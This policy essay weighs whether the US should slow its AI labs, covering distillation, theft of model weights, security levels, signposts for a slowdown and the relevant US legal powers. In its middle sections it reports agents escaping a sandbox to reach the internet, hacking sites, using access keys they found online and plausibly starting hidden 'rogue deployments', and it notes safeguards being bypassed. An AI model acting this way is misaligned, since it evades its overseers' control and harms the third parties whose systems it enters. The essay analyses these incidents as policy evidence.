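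A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson called the accusations unfounded and credited China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength", according to Chan (2026), in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*. The commerce ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington punished Chinese firms for it. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, add that the agencies published no evidence. The commerce ministry is right that distillation is common, but neither ministry's reply, as reported, addressed the fake accounts and stolen credentials, the most specific part of the accusations.

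### Can American labs stop distillation?

Banning accounts works poorly. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved to a second pool of accounts. Technical defences seem to work better. Z.ai tried to copy Fable's hacking skills, gave up because of the model's safeguards, and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, which it judged less protected.

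That episode suggests the least protected lab largely determines how much leaks. A government already regulating every frontier lab could require them all to meet one standard. The three agencies recommend that companies share information about suspicious accounts and subtly alter the answers they give suspected distillers. Anthropic also wants Congress to make clear that these campaigns are illegal.

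A lab can prevent distillation of a model by not releasing it. Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, neither of which the general public could use. Chinese labs could still distil the models that stayed on sale during a slowdown, but any lead beyond those models would consist of unreleased models and secret methods, which a rival would have to steal.

### Thefts and leaks so far

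By 2024 at least one leading model, and perhaps a second, had leaked irreversibly. RAND cited leaks at Meta and the French company Mistral. Neither leak was a state operation. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 article, describes two break-ins at leading American labs. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and learned private details of its technology. In April 2026 an unauthorised group reportedly reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's access on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. This let the group use the model, which is less serious than having its weights.

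In the best-known prosecution, the US Justice Department charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, in March 2024 with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres over about a year while secretly working with Chinese companies. A jury convicted Ding in January 2026. Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated spying through people as highly feasible even for weak attackers.

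### Five levels of security

RAND's 2024 study defined five security levels by which attackers a lab could probably stop. AI 2027's *Security Forecast* summarises the resources behind the strongest attacks.

| Level | Attackers a lab could probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders, with a team of about ten professionals |
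| 4 | Routine operations by leading intelligence agencies, with about 100 people, a year and up to $10 million |
| 5 | The top priorities of the most capable states, with about 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion |

A government that uses its lead to slow down its own labs has to plan for theft attempts by a well-funded rival state. If China believed that American labs were close to superintelligence, stealing their best model would surely be one of its top priorities, and the model would be worth more than $1 billion to it.

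According to *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, labs do not publish their security levels, so outsiders have to estimate them. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the frontier labs at roughly level 3. Parrack thinks they are not on course to withstand an attack by a state and would probably need help. The labs' trouble containing their own models also suggests weak security. Parrack notes that OpenAI has warned more than 100 organisations about misaligned activity by its agents.

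### What the top level would cost

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of requirements for level 5. It comes from the non-profit SL5 Task Force, whose more than 50 participants include lab decision-makers, data-centre operators and national security leaders, according to *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The group wants level 5 to be achievable by 2028 or 2029, and labs to be able to switch to it within six months of deciding to. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national effort to get there.

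Weights are easier to protect than methods. Weights fill terabytes, so a lab can watch for large transfers, and most staff can use a model through an interface that doesn't let them copy it. A method can be simple enough to explain in a phone call. To protect methods at level 4 or 5, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect a lab to need isolated buildings shielded against electronic eavesdropping, government-style vetting of staff, limits on researchers' travel and communication, and work divided so that few people know all of it. Some of these measures might be impossible without government help.

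Losing staff and speed is probably a bigger obstacle to strong security than money. A defence that cost ten times as much as the largest attack in RAND's scheme would come to $10 billion, or about 1.5 percent of what America's biggest technology companies are spending on data centres this year. But some researchers would fail vetting or refuse to work under strict security rules, and the rest would share ideas more slowly. No competing lab would accept these losses alone. A lab under a government-led slowdown has less reason to object, because it is giving up speed anyway and its American competitors face the same rules.

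### Does slowing down make theft more or less likely?

Parrack's argument that pacing buys time to secure the labs works only for a long slowdown. If level 5 becomes possible at the end of 2028 and takes six months to switch on, labs could have it by mid-2029. A one-year slowdown that began in January 2027 would end long before then, and a three-year one would have about six months left. Extra money and staff could bring the date forward, but shielded buildings and vetted suppliers take time. A government that wants a short slowdown would have to start securing the labs well before it began.

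The opposite worry is that holding a model back for years gives thieves more time to steal it. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a thief has a 2 percent chance of success each month, and better security would cut this to 0.2 percent.

| Length of slowdown | Security never improves | Improves after 12 months | Improves beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 22% | 22% | 2% |
| 2 years | 38% | 23% | 5% |
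| 3 years | 52% | 25% | 7% |

The danger grows quickly with time only if security stays poor. If security improves after a year, the two later years together add about three points. Improving security early therefore matters more than the length of the slowdown, if the improvement is as large as assumed here and lasts. It might not last, because attackers will have better AI too. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents automatically rebuilt its malware whenever security software detected it.

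Labs that keep racing also risk theft every month, but a stolen model would stay competitive for longer during a halt. If American labs kept racing, they would soon overtake it with a newer model. During a halt, it would still equal America's best a year later, and the thief would be free to improve it. Situational Awareness, a 2024 essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, warned that China could steal an automated AI researcher and, with less caution, reach superintelligence first. A halt at American labs would make that easier. But three more years of racing would produce much more dangerous models to steal.

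The risk of theft weakens the case for sprinting ahead and then stopping, because the most valuable model would sit in a poorly secured lab for the whole delay. Slowing down earlier leaves less to steal while the labs improve their defences.

A theft would not necessarily force American labs back to full speed. Once the two countries were level, China would have little left to copy and would probably slow down, so American labs could match its pace and still put some of their compute into safety. They could no longer stop completely, so a theft would do more damage to a plan that depends on a halt than to one that keeps pace with China.

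### Secrecy and outside checks

An unreleased model is easier to guard than a commercial one because it needs no connection to the public internet. But it is also harder for outsiders to check, because each safety tester given access is another person a spy could approach. Chen and Li cite a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic declined to give its latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute for pre-release testing, which worried British officials. According to the report, the reason was American protectionism more than security, but a lab at level 5 would have a stronger reason to refuse.

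Labs could reduce the conflict by bringing testers into the secured site and letting them question the model but not copy it. Labs could also protect some things more strictly than others. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say a lab might reasonably guard its weights at level 4 and its methods at level 2. Researchers could then still publish safety work and criticise each other's results while the model stayed secured.

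But some safety research is hard to separate from methods that make models more capable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, as an example of a valuable secret. It made models both better aligned and much more useful. If a lab discovered something similar during a slowdown, publishing it could make Chinese models safer but also shorten America's lead.

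## At what point should the lead be spent?

If a slowdown starts too early, researchers spend it studying models unlike the dangerous ones and too weak to help much. If it starts too late, nobody may be able to control the models, or China may already have stolen them. A government can prepare by choosing signposts, which are capabilities or events at which it will slow down. By December 2026 labs had reached some of the obvious signposts, and experts disagreed about others.

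### Waiting or starting now

The case for waiting depends on there being a period when AI can do useful alignment research and people can still control it. Researchers could then study systems close to superintelligence, as Alexander recommends, and might also work much faster. Cotra (2026) estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that AI already makes Anthropic's researchers perhaps ten times as fast. If later models sped up alignment research as much, a month in that period would be worth ten months of unaided work.

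But a government that waits for good AI alignment researchers may find that an intelligence explosion has already begun. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that labs have made the most progress in coding and maths, where a computer can check the answers. When METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Alignment research needs this sort of judgement, because a wrong conclusion about a model's honesty can look right. Capability research is easier to check, so AI might automate it first.

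People may also lose control of AI sooner than advocates of waiting assume. In spring 2026, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without people knowing.

Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious about a deal. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compares the labs to a driver in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. He argues that the driver should stop, because slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 would not make the driver safe. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a pause as "both infeasible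 and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that companies can build it safely if they slow down enough.

Häggström's comparison leaves out the rival. A driver can stop until the fog clears, but a six-month lead allows a halt of perhaps six months to a year. If America used it all now, it would have no lead left when models became more dangerous. Pacing American labs to match China's speed would preserve the lead. Starting this early would also reduce the risk from theft. The best time to begin pacing is therefore earlier than the best time for a full halt.

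### How much of the research AI does

The signpost closest to the danger is the point at which AI does nearly all AI research. Evaluators judge this from tests, interviews with researchers and information from the lab. In September, METR (2026) thought it unlikely that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, but was uncertain. A law that said "most" instead of "nearly all" would be harder to apply. In the newsletter post *AI*, Parekh (2026) describes a stage in which AI does most of the work while people supervise, and thinks the labs have already reached it.

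A government could instead measure how much faster research has become. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining this at Anthropic, using an internal index of model capability. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that other analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure was 1.4 when other labs' models were included. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

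The result also depends on what an evaluator measures, so one lab could correctly report either a twofold or a tenfold speed-up. Cotra reasons that if overall progress doubled while compute grew at its usual rate, research methods must have improved two to three times as fast as before. Researchers would have to speed up by more than that, because experiments also need compute. In a simple model where labour and compute matter equally, the speed of improvement grows with the square root of labour, so researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast. Cotra raises this to about ten because easy discoveries run out sooner.

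Some measures are less reliable. In May, METR criticised an Anthropic risk report for relying on a staff survey with too few respondents and imprecise questions. Code output can also mislead. According to a discussion of an analysis by METR's Thomas Kwa, making code easier to produce lets a team test more ideas without finding good ones any more often.

### One threshold, several readings

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatic" acceleration. According to Cotra's summary of the July 2026 version, Anthropic crosses it when its models improve at twice their fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research, and automation plausibly explains the increase.

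People soon disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. In August the public version of a company report said that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version called a higher figure plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but said they had plausibly crossed the threshold. In early November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, though Cotra thought it already had. By the end of the month, Anthropic had said it met the threshold, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026).

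METR's confidence interval includes values both above and below two, so better arguments would not have settled this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. A government using this signpost would need its own access to the data.

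Other labs have set different thresholds. In OpenAI's April 2025 framework, the most serious level for AI self-improvement required either a superhuman AI research scientist or progress five times as fast as in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework referred to progress substantially faster than historical rates and gave no number. Under those versions, a lab whose research had doubled in speed would cross Anthropic's threshold and perhaps Google DeepMind's, but fall well short of OpenAI's fivefold test. A government slowing every lab would need one threshold for all of them.

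### Task length

METR also measures the length of the tasks that models can finish alone. It times people on a set of tasks, gives models the same tasks, and fits a curve to each model's success rate. As Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains, METR uses this curve to find the task length at which a model would succeed 50 or 80 percent of the time. A simple version of the curve is

p = σ(β ln(h/t)),

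where t is the time a person needs, h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, σ is the S-shaped function used earlier for test scores, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, a model that finishes 40-hour tasks half the time can finish 10-hour tasks 80 percent of the time.

In METR's original data, the length of task that AI models could complete 50 percent of the time doubled every four months. A factor-of-two error in measuring that length would therefore shift the start of a slowdown by four months, which is the entire American lead by the lower estimates.

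Large errors are likely, because many of the tests are now too easy for the best models. In June METR tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities, though other evidence suggested that the model could not reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. METR has since added much longer tasks, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these abilities are still getting harder to measure. A lab could also raise its score by training on similar tasks, or hide a model's ability by submitting an older version.

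### Dangerous abilities and misalignment

Hacking ability is easier to test than biological ability, because evaluators can let a model attack a practice network. In the July tests that included Kimi K3, the best American models completed most of an attack of this kind. Evaluators cannot let a model build a pathogen, so tests of biological ability rely more on written questions and harmless laboratory tasks, and their results are easier to dispute. Both abilities are good reasons to restrict a model's release but weaker reasons to spend the lead, because a model could be dangerous in criminal hands long before it could build its own successor.

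Evidence of misalignment bears more directly on the risk of an AI takeover. Evaluators can look for it by testing models, reading their reasoning and checking records of what agents did. A clean result means little if the model can recognise a test, and developers can dismiss a bad result as an ordinary training fault. METR's spring finding about rogue deployments is a serious warning, but it concerns what agents could plausibly have done.

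### OpenAI's escaped agents

A serious incident is the hardest signpost to dismiss, and OpenAI had several in 2026. OpenAI improved the security of its test environments after its agents hacked Hugging Face over the summer, but Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that the changes were not enough.

On September 20 an internal OpenAI research model found a gap in the network filtering of a restricted training environment and reached the internet. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the shutdown system failed. OpenAI needed two and a half hours to stop the agent, according to Stan's *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (2026).

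OpenAI disclosed on September 25 that it was reviewing other incidents from the summer in which its agents had behaved unexpectedly while searching US government websites. Hours later, it announced a pause in training its latest models, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). Parrack lists further incidents in which agents took over a German software wiki and used it as a message board, downloaded US census data with access keys they had found online, and got into a non-public Medicare statistics portal in Australia. At the end of September, OpenAI cancelled the release of its latest model over safety concerns.

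Incidents can make a lab stop. But this pause came five days after the escape, and the public learned about the government websites weeks or months after the agents visited them. The first round of fixes also failed, so OpenAI had resumed work before solving the problem. A government that used incidents to decide when to spend its lead would need prompt reports from the labs and its own test of whether a fix was good enough for training to resume.

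The incidents did not make the government slow the other labs. Lawmakers called for ways to shut AI systems down, and a White House accord encouraged labs to let in outside evaluators. At the end of November, Amodei was still asking Congress for a speed limit on AI development.

The table gives a rough judgement of each signpost as of December 2026.

| Signpost | Reached? | Who holds the evidence | Likely error |
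|---|---|---|---|
| AI does nearly all AI research | Probably not | Labs | Noticed too late |
| Research goes twice as fast | Too close to call | Labs | Either way |
| Models finish long tasks alone | Depends on the length chosen | Labs and outside testers | Too early, if judgement lags |
| Dangerous hacking ability | Yes | Labs and outside testers | Too early |
| Evidence of misalignment | Partly | Labs | Too late, if models hide it |
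| Serious incident | Yes, several | Labs and victims | Too late |

### Amodei's waiting period

Under Amodei's proposed speed limit, a government wouldn't have to pick one moment to spend the lead. After a lab trained a significantly more capable model, it would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using that model to improve future ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Amodei wants to allow everyday uses of AI in research while preventing a chain of models that build their successors without human understanding.

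The rule would have more effect as research sped up. Suppose a lab could make no progress during a 75-day wait. If each generation of models took a year to build, the wait would add about 20 percent to that time. If automation cut the build time to 30 days, each generation would take 105 days with the wait, three and a half times as long. In practice the lab would keep working with its older models, so the effect would be smaller.

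Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, though its safety and security teams may use a new model at once. Lifland estimates that keeping the 14-day rule until AI could do nearly all white-collar work would delay that milestone by about four weeks, and the earlier milestone of fully automated AI research by about two. Häggström calculates that the rule would gain only 84 days over six generations of models, even if no progress were made during the waits. When he announced the wait, Amodei argued that it at least stops a new model from starting work on its successor immediately. He added that Anthropic might lengthen it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

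Competition helps explain why Anthropic chose 14 days. Amodei considers even the six-week delay to Anthropic's next training run substantial, because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. A government could impose 90 days on all of them without changing their order.

Labs could still weaken the rule by releasing many small upgrades, none of them "significantly" better than the last, or by continuing to train a model so that its waiting period never began. They could also describe capability research as safety work. Regulators would have to decide when training ends and which projects qualify for the exemption.

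Anthropic announced the wait and the training delay less than four weeks after METR published its estimate of the speed-up. Amodei said no incident had caused the training delay. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) had already given faster AI progress as the first reason for slowing down. This suggests that a lab can act on a measurement before a disaster happens, though the action so far has been small.

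### A rule with a false alarm and a miss

Suppose a government measures every three months how much research has sped up, and halts its labs when the result reaches a set threshold. Suppose also that a halt is premature when research is truly twice as fast as before, and necessary when it is three times as fast. Those two figures are invented. The measurement error comes from METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8, assuming that errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

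| Threshold | Chance of a false alarm at a true speed-up of 2 | Chance of a miss at a true speed-up of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.5% |
| 2.5 | 8% | 13% |
| 3 | 0.5% | 50% |

With the threshold at 2.5, a false alarm occurs if the true speed-up is 2 but evaluators measure 2.6, and the government halts the labs. Three months later, a better analysis corrects the figure. If China has kept moving at full American speed, America has lost half of a six-month lead studying models that were not yet dangerous enough to warrant a halt. A miss occurs if the true speed-up is 3 but evaluators measure 2.4. The labs continue for another three months and make progress that would have taken nine months at the old pace, perhaps enough to automate the rest of their research.

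If the two situations are equally likely, a threshold of 2 is better than 2.5 whenever a miss is more than about three and a half times as bad as a false alarm. Anyone who thinks a miss could lead to an AI takeover should therefore prefer the lower threshold. METR's October estimate of 1.9 was just below it. The true error is probably larger than the table assumes. If METR's wider range of 1.1 to 2.9 is a better guide, the chance of a false alarm at a threshold of 2.5 rises to 18 percent, and the chance of a miss rises to 23 percent.

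A low threshold means frequent false alarms, so the first response has to use up little of the lead. At a measured speed-up of 2, the government could hold its labs to China's pace. It could save the full halt for stronger evidence, such as a second reading well above 2 or another escape that a lab could not quickly stop.

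## What legal powers could make American labs slow down?

No American law lets an official order a lab to stop training a model because the model is dangerous. A president who wanted to slow the labs now would have to adapt powers that Congress wrote for factories, exports, sanctions and government purchasing. The Trump administration used two of these powers against Anthropic in 2026. One order led the company to take its best models offline within hours, but neither action prohibited it from training new ones.

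### The Defense Production Act

Title I of the Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950 lets the president make companies accept federal contracts and fill them before other orders, as the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains. The president must judge that this promotes national defence, which the act defines broadly enough to include emergency preparedness. The first Trump and Biden administrations both used the act during the COVID-19 pandemic.

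A priority order requires a company to do certain work first, so it could slow a lab only by taking up its compute. If the government ordered enough safety testing and cyber defence to occupy 45 percent of a lab's compute, that could displace as much capability research as the cut Larsen and Dean describe, from 64 to 19 percent of compute. If the lab spent $30 billion a year on compute, an invented round figure, the government would have to pay $13.5 billion a year for this work. The lab could also rent more chips elsewhere.

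Title I also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities. An allocation order might reserve data centres for serving customers and safety work, leaving little for training. To control a civilian market this way, the president must find that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that defence needs could not otherwise be met without serious disruption. That finding would be hard to justify for an order meant to slow research. In April 2020 the government used the allocation power to keep respirators and gloves from leaving the country, which is very different from telling a company to stop its own experiments. An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would limit control of a civilian market to one year, plus 180 days if the president reports to Congress that national defence requires it. That would allow a one-year slowdown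 but not a two-year one.

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act (DPA) lets the government demand reports and records. Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI used the DPA to make labs report training runs above 10^26 operations and the results of safety tests. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Marsh thinks section 705 could probably support a detailed count of the compute inside the United States. A government would need that count to enforce a cap on research compute, and it could start collecting the data without slowing anyone down.

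Section 708 of the Defense Production Act could help labs that want to slow down together. Competitors who agree to hold back a product risk breaking antitrust law, but this section gives them a legal defence if they act under a voluntary agreement that the government sponsors to meet a threat to national defence. In 2020 the government used it to let medical suppliers coordinate. Because joining is voluntary, a lab could refuse and carry on without slowing down.

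Most of the Defense Production Act has to be renewed every few years. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least 53 renewals since 1950 and reports a lapse in October and November 2025. The latest expiry date was September 30, 2026, and a pending House bill would extend the act by five years. Trump invoked the act on October 22 to expand oil production and refining, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Support U.S. Petroleum Capacity* (2026), so the administration evidently considers it in force. A few provisions, including Section 708, never expire, according to Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The priority and allocation powers do expire, so a pause that relied on allocation could lose its legal basis whenever Congress missed a renewal deadline.

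### The order against Fable and Mythos

Export-control law covers technology as well as goods. If a company gives controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, this can count as an export to that person's home country. The Commerce Department can also send one company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public comment.

Anthropic received such a letter on June 12, 2026, three days after it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The letter required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees, could use either model. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

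Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, described the discovery as making a cyber weapon operable. People close to the matter told The Irish Times for *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) that agencies within the Commerce Department had tested and approved Fable only days before its release. The department lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic trained a filter that blocked the technique more than 99 percent of the time.

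The order's legal basis was weak. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that one of the two provisions cited in the order concerns military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, yet the order covered foreigners everywhere. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had advised companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January the House passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law did not cover it.

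The department could reply that anyone who can query a model can distil it. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay in the Harvard Law Review, finds this unconvincing because the rule on releases to foreigners inside the country exempts object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though people can sometimes reconstruct the original program from it. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued over the order on June 23, while Anthropic chose to negotiate.

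A slowdown is supposed to restrict work on new models while customers keep using finished ones. This kind of order does the opposite, since customers lost access to a finished model while Anthropic's American researchers could still use it to build the next one, and had more compute for that work.

Controls on model weights would have a firmer legal basis. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, argues that they fit export law best because the weights are the technology itself. The labs' foreign employees would need a licence to work directly with the weights. That would slow research, although American staff could carry on, and it would also remove some of the people who make models safe.

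### When the government only has to ask

Later in June, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to approved users, and OpenAI released it in stages. An executive order of June 2 had set up a voluntary review of up to 30 days for new models and disclaimed mandatory licensing. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the government's actions still amount to a licensing system. The free-market R Street Institute calls the Fable order the "mandatory preclearance regime" that the executive order had ruled out.

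Informal pressure works partly because labs have now seen what the government can do to a company that refuses. But OpenAI agreed only to delay selling a finished product by weeks. Giving up most of its research for a year would hurt it far more, and a lab that thought its competitors might cheat would have good reason to refuse such a request.

This administration also shows little interest in making such a request. Sacks objected even to the June limits, warning that America would depart from its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril" (*AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, Axios, 2026). In late September six AI companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu,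 2026) sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

### Emergency powers and secrecy orders

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 is the basis for most American sanctions. Once the president declares an emergency over an unusual threat that comes largely from abroad, the government can block or regulate dealings in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest. The Treasury has used it to stop companies from providing some cloud services to Russia. A president could use it to cut off a lab's foreign investors or customers, but it does not clearly cover an American company training a model in Texas on its own chips. Government lawyers might argue that the act applies if the lab has foreign shareholders.

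The Supreme Court made such arguments riskier in February 2026. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, it ruled six to three that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs, because the power to regulate imports does not include the power to tax them. Three justices in the majority added that a president needs clear permission from Congress for a measure of such economic importance. An order halting research across the AI industry would face the same objection. IEEPA also bars the government from restricting "informational materials", which arguably include a model's outputs, according to the Harvard Law Review essay.

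The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 is an even poorer fit. It lets the government keep a patent application secret if publication could harm national security. In 1978 officials imposed a secrecy order on George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin who had applied to patent an encryption device, and withdrew it after protests. Such an order could prevent a lab from publishing a method, which might slow China's copying, but it would not slow the lab's own work. The lab could also avoid the order by never applying for a patent.

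### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The government can also refuse to buy from a lab. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had never given an American company. The Pentagon made the designation under two different laws, and Anthropic challenged both.

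A federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, blocked the government's ban in late March and struck down one designation on August 27. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that Lin found the government could not use national security as an excuse to punish a critic. Lin noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic, which made little sense if it really feared sabotage. A Pentagon official replied that Anthropic was still designated a risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*.

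The other designation survived under a 2018 law that lets an agency exclude a supplier if this is necessary to protect national security and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided on September 25 with one judge dissenting, the D.C. Circuit appeals court accepted that Claude's built-in limits had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. The court found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not to punish it for its views on regulation. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the trade group CCIA, objects that contractors can no longer be sure what counts as a supply-chain risk.

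Under the court's reasoning, the government could probably refuse to buy from labs that rejected a contract term limiting research compute. But losing those contracts would do the labs little harm. The Pentagon's 2025 agreement with Anthropic was worth up to $200 million, or about 0.3 percent of the company's annualised revenue in August 2026. Contractors cannot use Claude in Pentagon work but can use it for other customers, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. The Pentagon also used this power to make a lab loosen its limits, so a slowdown would depend on a government that wanted tighter ones.

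### Which powers would work tomorrow?

The table gives a rough judgement of what each power could do if the president acted at once.

| Power | Could it stop frontier training? | What it could do more reliably |
|---|---|---|
| DPA allocation | Possibly, on an untested reading | Move scarce supplies between uses |
| DPA priority orders | No | Put paid government work first |
| DPA section 705 | No | Count chips and training runs |
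| DPA section 708 | Only at labs that agree | Protect a joint slowdown from antitrust suits |
| Export controls | Only work by foreign staff | Keep weights from foreigners |
| IEEPA | Doubtful | Block foreign money and customers |
| Invention Secrecy Act | No | Keep patent applications secret |
| Procurement | No | Deny a lab federal business |

Allocation offers the best chance of a quick pause. An allocation order would be easier to defend if it limited research to a share of each lab's compute and left the rest for customers, because the government could then say it was allocating a scarce resource. Such a limit suits a plan to hold labs to China's pace better than it suits a complete halt.

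### What the courts could undo

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the seizure of most American steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* because neither the Constitution nor any law authorized the seizure. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's authority is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress. The Defense Production Act allowed the government to requisition property at the time, but the government considered the Act's procedures too slow. Congress let that power expire in 1953.

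A pause order would leave the labs privately owned, but it would still need authority from Congress. To challenge the order, a lab's lawyers could cite the lapsed requisition power, the bills on dangerous models that Congress has considered but not passed, and the president's own executive order, which disclaimed mandatory licensing.

Two Supreme Court decisions suggest that a temporary limit on training would probably not require the government to compensate labs, particularly if they could keep selling their existing models. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for property it takes, so it would owe the labs money if it took over their data centres. But it does not always have to pay when it orders owners to stop work. In 1942 the War Production Board closed gold mines so that miners would move to more useful metals, and in 1958 the Supreme Court held that the mine owners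 were owed nothing. In 2002 the court ruled that a 32-month ban on building near Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking.

Free-speech law protects publication more than it protects computing. In 1999 an appeals court ruled that the government could not require the mathematician Daniel Bernstein to get a licence before publishing encryption code. The court later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules. In 2001 another court decided that code is speech, but still upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because of what the program did. A limit on compute is therefore more likely to survive in court than a ban on research papers. Applying the limit to every lab would also be safer, since a company singled out after criticising the government could argue retaliation, as Anthropic did before Judge Lin.

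A court could block a pause long before finally deciding whether it was legal. Judge Lin blocked the government's ban on Anthropic about a month after the dispute came to a head. If a judge did the same to a planned one-year pause, America would have used a month of its lead and gained almost nothing. Since 2025 the Supreme Court has generally confined such injunctions to the parties that sue, so one lab might be freed from the limit while its competitors stayed bound by it, though they would soon sue too. Export controls are harder to challenge because Congress exempted them from most ordinary judicial review, but they are the wrong tool for stopping domestic research.

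### Bills that would let the government block a model

Congress could solve most of these problems by passing a law, and members have proposed several. The oldest is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, it would bar developers from deploying models trained with more than 10^26 operations unless they take part in a Department of Energy testing programme. The magazine Reason (2025) adds that violators would face fines of $1 million a day, and quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball calling the bill a "veto point on the future of AI." The department would also have to recommend ways to manage superintelligence, potentially including nationalisation.

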